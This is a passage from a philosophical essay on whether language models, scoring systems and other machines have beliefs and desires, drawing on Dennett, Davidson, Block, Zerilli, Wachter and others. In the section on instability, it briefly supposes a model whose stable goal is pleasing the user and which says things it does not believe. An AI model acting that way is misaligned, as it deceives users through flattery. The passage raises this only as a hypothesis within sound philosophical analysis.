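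Dennett's version of interpretationism is based on how we predict what something will do. He distinguished three ways of doing this, which he called stances. Someone playing against a chess computer could take the physical stance and work out its next move from its circuits and the laws of physics. She could take the design stance, assume that it works as its makers intended, and reason from its program. Or she could take the intentional stance and treat the computer as a rational agent. She would then work out what it ought to believe about the board and what it ought to want, and expect the move that best serves that goal given those beliefs. Against a strong program, only the intentional stance is practical. Dennett claimed that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably in a wide range of circumstances.

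*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) gives three criteria for a good explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. It must be accurate, it must make predictions in many circumstances that can be specified independently, and those predictions must be easy to derive. Explaining an apple's fall by its "desire" to reach the ground fails because we can tell that the apple has this desire only by seeing it fall. Explaining a friend's behavior by her desire for coffee passes, since it predicts that she will stop after a few cups and want more tomorrow, and no one could derive that from atomic physics. It is less obvious whether attributing beliefs to a credit scoring system would help explain its decisions once we have its formula.

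Davidson was an interpretationist as well as a causalist. He imagined an interpreter who knows neither a speaker's language nor her beliefs and must work out both together by assuming that she is mostly right and mostly consistent. He thought that an interpreter with all the evidence could learn everything there is to know about what she believes. Davidson could still say that beliefs cause actions, because he held that every mental event is also a physical event with physical effects. But his theory doesn't imply that a belief is a separate part of the brain that someone could alter. Dennett compared beliefs to centers of gravity. A captain can change how a ship rolls by moving the cargo, which shifts the ship's center of gravity, but the center of gravity isn't a separate part of the ship. According to interpretationism, then, we can use beliefs to predict reliably what someone will do,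 including what she would do if her beliefs were different, but each belief need not be a separate inner cause.

### Block's machine

Block devised a machine that separates these theories. He was attacking the idea that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to anything an interviewer might type. An hour's typing can produce only a finite number of conversations, so in principle a large team could list every one in which the second party's replies make sense. After each message from the interviewer, the machine searches this stored list for conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them.

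The same reasoning applies to belief. Suppose the interviewer mentions that it is raining, and over the next hour the machine recommends an umbrella, warns that the roads are slippery and says the cricket match probably won't go ahead. This fits someone who believes that it is raining and wants to be helpful. In a person, one state would cause all three remarks, and she would withdraw them all if someone persuaded her that the rain had stopped. But the programmers wrote each of the machine's remarks separately, and an engineer could delete the one about umbrellas without affecting the others. Nothing in the machine stands for rain. Changing its record of the conversation would change its replies, but that amounts to giving it a different input. The loan officer's colleague, who follows a printed card, works the same way on a much smaller scale.

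Representationalists and functionalists can therefore deny that the machine has beliefs. Schwitzgebel can too, up to a point, because the machine presumably has no experiences and draws no conclusions. A dispositionalist who counts only outward behavior has to say that the machine believes it is raining, and interpretationists seem to have to say so too.

Dennett, an interpretationist, has replied that nobody could build such a machine. An hour of typing at forty words a minute produces 2,400 words, which allows 1,000^2,400, or 10^7,200, different strings even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words. If just one in 10^7,000 of them made sense, the machine would still have to store 10^200 conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Any real system that talks this well must work out its replies from something far more compact, and it is hard to see how it could do so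 without keeping track of things like the rain.

Michael Pelczar rejects Block's verdict that the machine lacks intelligence. He argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that the right relation between inputs and outputs is enough for a mind, whatever the inner structure. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct reply to Block, accepts the verdict but attributes the lack of intelligence to the machine's linguistic behavior rather than its inner processes. Lederman and Mahowald suggest a further reply when they discuss ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords such as "father". Interpretationists can deny that ELIZA has beliefs, because its blunders are easier to predict from its simple design than from beliefs. But Block's machine makes no blunders, and one cannot predict its behavior from its design without reading the whole list.

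Dennett's reply is the best of these, but in it he concedes that intelligent behavior is good evidence of a certain inner organization. Whether changing a belief would have changed a decision depends on that organization. Interpretationism may be right about how people use the word "belief", but we can't use it to settle such counterfactuals unless we also know something about how the system works.

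### Do language models meet the conditions?

Language models write sentences that nobody has written before, so they are not lookup tables. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) take five conditions from existing theories of mental representation and argue that language models meet each of them.

- **Information.** Inner states must carry information about the world, which on most accounts means that they make some fact about it more probable. Probes can recover many such facts from a model's activations.
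- **Causal power.** The states must affect what the system does. Researchers have edited the activations of a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, and the edits changed its predictions.
- **Ordinary reasoning.** The states must lead to one another and to behavior in ways that make sense. In one study, GPT-4 judged whether a makeshift object, such as thick cloth on a stick, counted as a mop. Like human judges, it gave more weight to the object's structure and use than to its maker's purpose.
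- **Structure.** Relations among the states must mirror relations among the things they represent. After seeing a few reddish colors paired with numerical color codes, GPT-3 could give suitable codes for blues.
- **Selection.** The states must exist because some process favored them, as evolution favored toads with states that respond to small, dark, moving things. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training does the same for a network, although it adjusts weights deliberately towards lower error while mutations are random.

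These conditions are fairly easy to meet. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of them to a degree, but reply that language models satisfy them much more fully. Their evidence is weakest for ordinary reasoning, the condition closest to belief. They report that models can learn that A is B without learning that B is A, and that the Othello model may choose its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles.

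Beliefs and desires have to guide action, so a system can have representations without having either. Goldstein and Levinstein reach no verdict on whether automated systems meet this requirement. They cite coding agents, language models that can edit files and run programs, as evidence in favor. These agents divide a large task into parts, test their work and revise a plan that fails, so they are naturally described as wanting to finish the task. Goldstein and Levinstein also give evidence against, noting that users set the goals, that agents often start each session without memories of the last, and that training may produce shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. The point about users is weak, since employees also get many of their goals from someone else. The point about memory applies less to products that save notes between sessions.

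They consider instability the most serious threat. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to say that the model was pursuing one goal by whatever means were available. One response is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so that a model playing chess wants to win and the same model writing a poem doesn't care about chess. This would allow counterfactuals about a state within a conversation, but not predictions from one conversation to the next. Another response is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and achieves it by saying things it doesn't believe. That could be true, but without independent evidence of what the model believes, any inconsistency could be explained as a lie.

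Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to settle the matter more easily than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a model.

### Two arguments that language models have beliefs

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from what anyone can observe rather than from a theory of belief. When ChatGPT is asked for the capital of France, they say, it understands the question and answers it. They then assume that mental capacities are connected. Someone who answers a question, for example, has normally understood it, has a view about the answer and means to give it. They conclude from such connections that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and intentions, though they take no position on whether it is conscious. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the term "inflationism" for any claim that language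 models have mental states, and singles out their book as a broad defense of it.

Much of Cappelen and Dever's case consists of replies to sceptics. Some sceptics say that a language model is just autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever answer that a van Gogh painting is pigment in oil, but nobody concludes that it is only pigment in oil. Other sceptics infer from a model's mistakes that it has no mind. Cappelen and Dever reply that children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, and no one doubts that children have thoughts. Both replies are sound, but they only remove objections.

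The positive argument has a gap, because Block's machine would also name the capital of France. Someone who doubts that a machine has beliefs will also doubt that it "answered" in the full sense, and the links between answering, understanding and believing come from our experience of people. Cappelen and Dever also deny that studying a network's inner mechanisms can reveal its mental states. If they are right, a model could have beliefs that no one could find and change to see what happened, and state counterfactuals would lose their most direct test.

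Lederman and Mahowald give a narrower argument. They begin by defending a view they call bibliotechnism, that language models resemble libraries or photocopiers and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because its author did. New sentences can inherit meaning in a similar way. If a program replaces "Shakespeare" with "Plato" in the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the result is false but still means something.

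New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe the person under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, yet nobody in the training data had used it for him. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something. If the model has no intentions, someone else's intentions must determine what the name refers to, and Lederman and Mahowald find a problem with every candidate.

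- The people who rated the model's answers during training are not essential, because models without such training can probably do the same.
- The developers may have built the model for some other purpose, such as measuring how probable sentences are.
- The user might not exist, since a random process could produce the same prompt by chance.
- The readers' intentions prove too much. If a frog's croak happened to sound like "rain" and reliably came before wet weather, listeners could learn from it, but the frog would not have used an English word.

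If language models have intentions, the puzzle disappears. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that this is some evidence for beliefs, desires and intentions as interpretationists understand them. They have some sympathy for the alternative of denying that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. Their argument handles Block's machine better than Cappelen and Dever's does, because the programmers of that machine would have chosen the name. But the beliefs it supports require no particular inner state, so it does not show that anything in the model would support a state counterfactual.

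### Grounds for doubt

In "Talking About Large Language Models" (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned against describing language models with words like "believes" and "knows". A model that continues "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi" has found a likely next word, which is different from knowing where Burundi is. He also argued that believing something involves being able to check it against the world, which a model that only continues text cannot do. His warning is useful because people who hear that a model "believes" something will assume it resembles human believers in many other ways.

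The fact that developers train a model to predict words is not strong evidence that it has no beliefs, because the training goal does not determine how the model makes its predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict what people write about it. They also answer the worry that a system cannot revise its beliefs once its weights stop changing. The model's activations still change when a user supplies new evidence, so it could revise its current beliefs even if its weights kept the old ones.

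Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window", thinking it is the animal, when everyone else can see it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, so what "bat" meant depended on her intention rather than on the most sensible interpretation. Sita has this intention if a concept of the animal, distinct from the concept of the cricket bat, explains why she spoke, even if the intention is not conscious or explicit.

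Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that language models cannot meet even this modest condition. Their main reason is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only when the word enters the network. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then updates those numbers with information from the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Experiments are needed to test whether this difference explains what the model writes.

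Their second argument is about an imaginary community that writes exactly the same texts as English speakers but means something very different by them. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so the weights can't depend on what the words mean. But people who used "snow" to mean sand would not write that it melts in spring, so the same texts could arise only if the two worlds had matching structures throughout. Many philosophers also accept that two people could have identical brains but think about different things because their surroundings differed. The argument shows that a model's inner workings do not by themselves determine what its words refer to, and the same may be true of our brains.

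Davidson set a higher standard. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and later essays, he argued that believing something requires understanding that one could be mistaken, and that only a creature that interprets the speech of others could understand this. He also argued that belief requires a world shared with other speakers. Two speakers are thinking about a table, and not about light striking their eyes, because they both react to the table and to each other's reactions. Language models use language, but a model that processes only text never encounters a table. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem by imagining a clever octopus that listens in on messages between people on two islands and learns to imitate them. They argued that the octopus could not give useful advice if one of the islanders invented a catapult and asked for help with it.

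Davidson's standard would also deny beliefs to dogs and infants, which most people find unacceptable. The demand for contact with the world is more plausible, but it does not exclude all language models. Goldstein and Levinstein note that some models process images, and that one controls a robot arm that can find and pick up a bag of chips on a counter. They also argue that an octopus could infer what lies behind the messages, as scientists infer the existence of things too small to see. So Davidson's argument gives us reason to be less confident in attributing beliefs to a system when it has only text and nobody can compare its words with its actions.

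Finally, some philosophers hold that only conscious beings have beliefs. John Searle argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that a state is mental only if its holder could in principle be conscious of it. Someone can want water without wanting H₂O, even though they are the same substance, and Searle thought only a point of view could explain the difference. If he is right, a machine can have beliefs only if it could be conscious, and there is no agreed test for that.

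The best reply to Searle is that experience does not obviously help explain a decision. The loan officer's belief and desire explain her refusal without any mention of how they feel to her. The difference between thinking of something as water and thinking of it as H₂O can also show up in what someone does and infers, since a person who wants water may ignore a bottle labeled "H₂O". Someone who sides with Searle can refuse to call a machine's states beliefs and still ask whether those states represent the applicant's prospects and whether changing them would change the decision.

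### What each theory demands

The evidence that would show that a machine has beliefs and desires depends on the theory.

| Theory | To believe that *P* | To desire that *P* | What a machine would need | What the theory promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism (Fodor) | To have an inner representation of *P* and use it as a premise | To have an inner representation of *P* and use it as a goal | Activations that mean *P* and affect later computation accordingly | State counterfactuals about an inner cause |
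| Functionalism (Lewis) | To be in a state with the usual causes and effects of believing *P* | To be in a state with the usual causes and effects of wanting *P* | States that respond to evidence and combine to produce output | State counterfactuals, though perhaps not for one belief at a time |
| Dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel) | To be inclined to act, think and feel as people who believe *P* typically do | To be inclined to pursue *P* and welcome it | Stable tendencies across many situations, and experiences for a full match | Reliable prediction, and an inner cause only on some versions |
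| Interpretationism (Dennett, Davidson) | To behave in ways that a belief that *P* helps to explain best | To behave in ways that a desire for *P* helps to explain best | Behavior that beliefs and desires predict accurately, widely and easily; for Davidson, also language and a shared world | Reliable prediction |

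## Does a credit or parole scoring system have beliefs and desires?

The computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that even a thermostat has beliefs. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) gives it three: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. Its only goal is that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather or even about whether the heating is on. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat and that he chose the example partly to provoke. He still considered the ascription legitimate, because it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Such ascriptions become useful when they help someone predict or repair a machine. When the upstairs of his house overheated, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly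 believed it was cold there. The actual cause was a stuck valve, which kept a controller from shutting off the hot water.

A few years later, McCarthy's *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) applied the idea to banks. A cash machine might believe that there is enough money in an account, and a more elaborate one that handled loans might believe that "This person is a good credit risk". McCarthy's view resembles interpretationism, except that his technical paper defines belief by a machine's internal states and not by its behavior alone. A rule *B*(*s*, *p*) specifies whether the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. Under a good rule, the beliefs are reasonably consistent and change sensibly as information comes in. The rule accounts for as much behavior as possible by assuming that the machine does what it thinks will achieve its goals, and it ascribes no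 more beliefs than necessary, so it ascribes none to stones.

McCarthy used a state counterfactual to define deliberate action. He proposed that a machine's output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. This makes sense only if we can describe the machine as a set of components and change one while leaving the others alone, and he thought such descriptions are usually approximate. A thermostat easily passes this kind of test, since an engineer could force it into its "too cold" state in a warm room, without touching the dial, and it would call for heat. But this state has only one kind of cause and one kind of effect, so calling it a belief tells us very little.

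### Programs with beliefs written in

Some programmers build beliefs and goals into their software on purpose. Belief-desire-intention software, which engineers use to program robots and other agents, follows the outline of the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human planning. Bratman argued that intentions involve a commitment that desires lack. Someone can want both to go to a party and to stay at home, but once she intends to go, she starts planning around it. A typical program of this kind keeps a database of beliefs, a list of goals and a library of plans. Its intentions are the plans it has started to carry out. The program repeatedly takes in new events, updates its beliefs, selects plans that suit its goals, carries out the next step and drops any plan that has become impossible.

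A loan program built this way might store the entry "applicant 17 will probably repay", the goal of earning interest, and a plan to lend when both are present. If an engineer deleted the entry but left the applicant's file and the goal unchanged, the program would refuse the loan. She could also restore the entry and delete the goal. The program therefore supports state counterfactuals about both the entry and the goal, much as the loan officer does about her belief and desire.

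The labels alone don't show that the program has beliefs or desires. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then concluded that it understood. The engineer's test would give the same result if the entry were called "X17". The entry resembles a belief because the program creates it from evidence about the applicant and uses it when planning.

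A trained scoring system has no explicit entries for beliefs or desires. Its developers choose the facts it receives and the outcome it should predict, but nobody writes in a belief such as "will probably repay" or a goal such as earning interest, so if the system has any beliefs or desires, someone has to find them.

### Zerilli's parole network

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli (2022) focuses on explanations that let people judge whether a decision was justified. Officials normally give such explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. For example, a council might say that it banned tall buildings because it wanted to protect a park and believed the ban was necessary to do so. It would not be expected to describe what happened in the councillors' brains.

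According to Zerilli, the council's explanation is good enough because it is brief, so people can grasp it, and it tracks behavior, so people can predict what the council would do in similar cases. Successful predictions are evidence that the council acted on the considerations it stated. He argues that a brief explanation that predicts a machine's behavior in the same way is often enough to judge the machine's decision, even if it greatly simplifies what happens inside. He adopts Dennett's intentional stance and says he uses "belief" by analogy. Something in the machine, or in the pattern of its behavior, plays the same role in interpreting the machine as a belief does in interpreting a person.

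Zerilli's main example is a neural network, described by Turgut Ozkan in 2017, that uses 80 facts about each offender to classify their risk of reoffending. Zerilli counts these 80 inputs as the network's beliefs about the case, like a chess program's beliefs about where the pieces are. He counts the generalizations it learned in training, which are stored implicitly in its weights, as its standing beliefs. These might include that offenders over 21 whose offence exceeds 8 out of 10 in seriousness are high risk, and that well-behaved prisoners are low risk. If the network has few other generalizations, anyone who knows these could predict that it will class a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 as low risk.

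Knowing these beliefs would also let people criticize a decision. If the network associated Hispanic heritage with crime, a prisoner who knew this could challenge his score without seeing the network's weights. Zerilli's other example is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues exposed this with LIME, a method that alters an input in many small ways and fits a simple model to the results. Someone who knows the classifier relied on snow can dismiss its answer, because snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf.

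Real systems may not be this easy to summarize. Zerilli cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid as evidence that two facts, age and previous convictions, were enough to predict the output of a risk tool that used 137. But Dressel and Farid showed that a model with those two facts predicted *reoffending* about as accurately as the tool did. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about many individual prisoners.

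The inputs are weak candidates for beliefs. A loan officer can read in a file that an applicant earns 40,000 and doubt it, but a scoring system has no view of the applicant's income apart from the number it receives. "If it had believed that she earned more" therefore means only "if the file had shown a higher figure", so for the inputs, the state counterfactual is the same as the input counterfactual.

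Tracking behavior is also a weaker test than it appears, because an explanation can track what a model does and still cite a belief that had no influence on the score. Zerilli discusses a model that never receives an offender's race but does receive age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores well, and he considers it valuable for that reason, though somewhat misleading. But if someone changed an offender's recorded race and left his age and criminal history alone, his score would stay the same.

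### What would a scoring system want?

Desires are harder to identify than beliefs. Zerilli suggests looking to the system's function, which for the parole network is to assign risk scores to prisoners. The main difficulty, which he raises himself, is that the network's goal then seems to reduce to doing what it does. A thermostat restores the temperature after someone opens a window, and a chess program looks for another way to win when its opponent blocks the first, but the parole network only reproduces the kind of response it learned in training.

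Zerilli replies with a human example. If someone believes that certain traits go with reoffending, nobody can predict what he will do about it without also knowing that he sits on a parole board and aims to judge prisoners fairly. He might instead be corrupt and stand to gain from a dangerous prisoner's release. Goals therefore help explain decisions, even when they sound trivial. Machine learning systems have no ulterior motives, Zerilli argues, so it is always safe to assume that a system's goal is to act on its beliefs. He concedes that its desires will be trivial compared with its beliefs.

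This example counts against Zerilli's view. The parole officer's goal helps explain his decision because it could have been different while his beliefs stayed the same. An honest officer and a corrupt one could agree about every risk and still make opposite recommendations. We cannot make the same comparison for the network, because its inputs and weights fix the score whatever goal anyone ascribes to it. In a footnote, Zerilli suggests that the network wants to assign a category, in a fuller sense, when strong evidence for that category outweighs weaker evidence against it. But this does not show that the network wants anything, since kitchen scales also tip towards the heavier side without wanting to.

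The cut-off in credit scoring does function like a desire. Like the loan officer's threshold of 80%, it can reflect how much a default matters. A lender that became less concerned about defaults could lower its cut-off and approve more people without changing any of the weights. So it can be true that the lender would have approved a rejected applicant if it had cared less about defaults. But that desire is the lender's, and the scoring system only applies the resulting cut-off.

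### Counterfactual explanations

Many explanations of automated decisions make no claim about a system's inner states. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people only how a decision depended on the facts about them. Their explanations are input counterfactuals, in which some facts in the file change and the rest stay the same. The ideal explanation describes the smallest change that would produce the desired result.

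A computer can find that change by reversing the logic of training. Training keeps the past cases fixed and adjusts the weights. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the case, looking for an altered file *x*′ that solves:

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the real file, *f*(*x*′) is the score of the altered file and *y*′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalizes missing that score, and the second penalizes straying from the real file. The number λ sets the balance between them. The computer finds the best *x*′, increases λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest:

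*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of fact *k*, which is the median distance between people's values for that fact and the median value in the data. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less when people vary widely on that fact. Because the formula adds up absolute differences, it also favors solutions that change only a few facts, which makes them easier to explain.

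Consider a lender that uses the formula:

score = 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.8 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 1.5. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and one missed payment scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so the lender refuses her.

| Income (thousands) | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1.2 | refuse |
| 46 | 1 | 1.5 | approve |
| 40 | 0 | 2.0 | approve |
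| 40 | 0.625 | 1.5 | approve |

Suppose the median absolute deviation is 12,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. Raising her income to 46,000 is then a change of 6,000/12,000 = 0.5, and removing the missed payment is a change of 1. An unrestricted search would find a smaller change of 0.375, by reducing missed payments from 1 to 0.625, but missed payments come only in whole numbers.

Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam results. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search produced fractions and negative numbers. They solved this by holding race at each permitted value in turn and keeping the nearest result. In the loan example, the same method gives an income of 46,000. If incomes varied less, with a median absolute deviation of 5, the same raise would count as a distance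 of 1.2, and the nearest change would be a clean payment record. Because the smallest change depends on how one measures distance, Wachter and colleagues recommend offering people several counterfactuals.

A counterfactual can show that a network's prediction depended on race. One black student would have had an average predicted grade if his exam score had been 33.5 and he had been white. Wachter and colleagues warn that race may still have mattered when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

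### The same answers from a table

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a large table. For each income, in whole thousands, and each number of missed payments, the table lists "approve" or "refuse", and it always agrees with the formula. The applicant would still have got the loan with an income of 46,000 or with no missed payment. The loan officer and her colleague with the printed card likewise shared all their input counterfactuals. Even the nearest change that would have got the applicant the loan is the same, because the distance between two files doesn't depend on the system.

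The formula and the table differ in what an engineer can change inside them. She could let the formula compute 1.2, then overwrite that score with 1.6 and get an approval without changing the file. Or she could halve the weight on missed payments to 0.4, which also gives 1.6. The table has no score or weight to change. Counterfactual explanations cannot reveal a belief or a desire, because they are the same whether or not the system contains anything that could be one.

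The overwritten score is arguably a belief. The simplest scoring systems use a squashing step to convert scores to percentages, which turns 1.2 into about 77% and the cut-off into about 82%. If training has made such figures accurate, the score represents the applicant's chance of repaying, and the lender's decision follows from it. But in this example the score is used only to check whether the applicant meets the cut-off, whereas the loan officer's belief would also affect the interest rate she suggested, what she told a colleague and how surprised she was by a default. A functionalist could say that the formula has a belief about repayment in the thin sense in which McCarthy said that the thermostat has beliefs.

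The weight of −0.8 is harder to classify. It could express a belief that people who miss payments tend to default, or a dislike of people who miss payments, whether or not they later default. The arithmetic would be the same either way. The way the weight arose favors belief, because training adjusted it to match what past borrowers did, much as someone corrects a record to match what a shopper bought. If a lender had instead set it to −0.8 by hand because he disapproved of missed payments, the number would have been chosen to fit his wishes.

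Wachter and colleagues also use the word "belief", but for the thing they are explaining, whereas a reason explanation uses a belief to explain a decision. They adapt a condition from the theory of knowledge, "If q were false, S would not believe p", and treat *q* as explaining why *S* believes *p*. In their version, the fact in the file takes the place of *q* and the system's score takes the place of the belief.

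### Are these reason explanations?

Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that current explanation methods fail to give a machine's reasons on any general view of reasons, and he names Zerilli as an opponent. Some philosophers think that reason explanations cite an agent's causal or dispositional states. On this view, Graff says, it is unclear how an opaque model's states could ground the normative attitudes that characterize motivating reasons. The loan officer takes a missed payment to *count against* lending, whereas the formula subtracts 0.8 for it.

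Davidson's account leads to the same result as Graff's. A follower of Davidson could object that Graff's is too demanding, since the man with an urge to drink paint need not think that anything counts in favor of drinking it. But even that man has a pro attitude of his own, and the scoring system has nothing comparable.

Others think that a reason explanation interprets a decision by showing it in a favorable light from the decision-maker's point of view. Graff argues that anyone who offers such an explanation must be able to say why the decision-maker saw things that way, which requires the decision-maker to have recognizable beliefs and concerns. A loan officer who is asked why a missed payment mattered can say that people who miss payments often default and that she would lose money. But if someone asks why snow counted in favor of "wolf", the only answer is that the wolves in the training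 photographs usually had snow behind them. That explains how the classifier came to respond to snow, but it doesn't identify any belief or concern that made snow seem relevant to the classifier.

Zerilli's best answer is already in his paper, where he allows that explanations that don't mention beliefs or desires may also be enough to judge a decision, provided they are brief and predict well. For example, "the classifier responds to snow" supports the same criticism as "the classifier believes that snow indicates a wolf". He can therefore accept that these are not reason explanations and still argue that people can judge many decisions without a full account of the mechanism. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues against a separate part of his case, the comparison with human decision-makers.

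The answer preserves Zerilli's practical conclusion, but it also makes the talk of belief unnecessary. That would hardly matter if the talk were only shorthand, but Graff worries that it will give users false expectations and lead them to rely on such systems too much. An applicant who hears that the model "believed" she was a bad risk may suppose that it considered her circumstances and that a good argument could have changed its mind. For scoring systems, Graff has the better case, because "belief" adds little to a plain statement of which facts affected the score.

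### Intentions imputed from behavior

Systems that act over many steps give an observer more to work with. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, developed a way to impute desires and intentions to an agent without looking inside it. They watch the agent, sort the situations it meets into a manageable number of states, and count how often it takes each action in each state and what happens next. A person then proposes a desire *d*, which consists of an action *a* and the states in which performing it would fulfil the desire. The agent's intention to fulfil *d* from state *s* is the probability that it will eventually do so:

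*I*(*s*) = Σ P(path) × P(*a* | last state of the path)

The sum covers every path from *s* to a state where the desire can be fulfilled. The observer picks a commitment threshold, such as 50%, and credits the agent with the intention only if the sum is above it. With a lower threshold, the observer can explain more of what the agent does but is wrong more often.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this on pairs of agents that cook and serve onion soup in a video game, using 1,500 recorded episodes. In one state, an agent stood in front of a finished pot, holding a dish. Its intention to serve soup was 50.5%, so the method explained its next move, filling the dish, as a step towards serving. The graph also helped explain the low figure. The agent often let its partner serve, because the partner was near the dishes and might be about to take one, and would stop cooking if it got stuck holding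 a dish.

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes applying the method to data from self-driving cars, where one explanation might be that a car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid a collision. She notes that the intention score is flawed because it combines how strongly the agent's choices favor an outcome with how easy that outcome is to reach in its surroundings. She proposes calculating how likely the agent could make the outcome, at most, if it chose every action for that purpose, and comparing its actual intention with this maximum.

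The repair helps when a capable agent neglects something it could easily do, but it cannot always distinguish an agent that pursues an outcome from one whose circumstances lead it there. An agent moving at random in a corridor with one exit would eventually leave, so its attributed intention to leave is 100%. The maximum is also 100%, so the comparison would suggest that the agent was pursuing the exit perfectly. Blocking the exit and opening another would be more informative, because an agent that wanted to get out should change its route. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may have no explicit intentions, but defend the attributions as useful and reliable.

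This method has almost nothing to measure in the parole network. The network receives a file, produces a score and stops, so it has no intermediate steps in which it could persist or change course. The method would put the network's "intention" to give a prisoner a high score at 100% if it gives him one and at zero if it doesn't.

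## Can one belief be singled out as the cause of a neural network's decision?

The loan formula computed a single score, which an engineer could overwrite without changing anything else. Larger networks spread their information over millions or billions of weights, and a single weight need not correspond to a single belief. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like a network of this kind, people have no beliefs. Their argument, unlike Churchland's case for eliminativism, depends on how a network stores information, so it is directly relevant to machines.

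### The argument from shared storage

We normally assume that there is a fact about which of a person's reasons he acted on. For example, a cyclist may want to lose weight but ride only because his car is at the garage. We make the same assumption about the beliefs that lead someone to a conclusion. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

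Ramsey and colleagues call this assumption propositional modularity. Under this assumption, beliefs have meaning, cause behavior and other beliefs, and are separate enough for one to be active while another is idle. Someone can also lose a single belief. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

To show what a memory without separate beliefs would look like, they trained a small network to judge sixteen statements about animals. It had 16 input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. Eight digits of the input stood for the animal and eight for the attribute, as in these five cases:

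| Statement | Animal | Attribute | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | true |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | false |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 | 00111111 | false |

Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for all ten true statements and below 0.1 for all six false ones. The network also gave the right answers for two statements it was not trained on, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

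Such a network has 68 weights and five added constants. Each answer depends on many of these numbers, and each number affects many answers, so no single part of the network stores the belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same statements plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, but none of the differences could be identified as the belief that fish have eggs.

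They did not claim that human memory works this way. Their conclusion applied only if such networks describe human psychology itself and not just the brain wiring that underlies it. There is less doubt that artificial networks work this way, since training does store many facts in the same weights.

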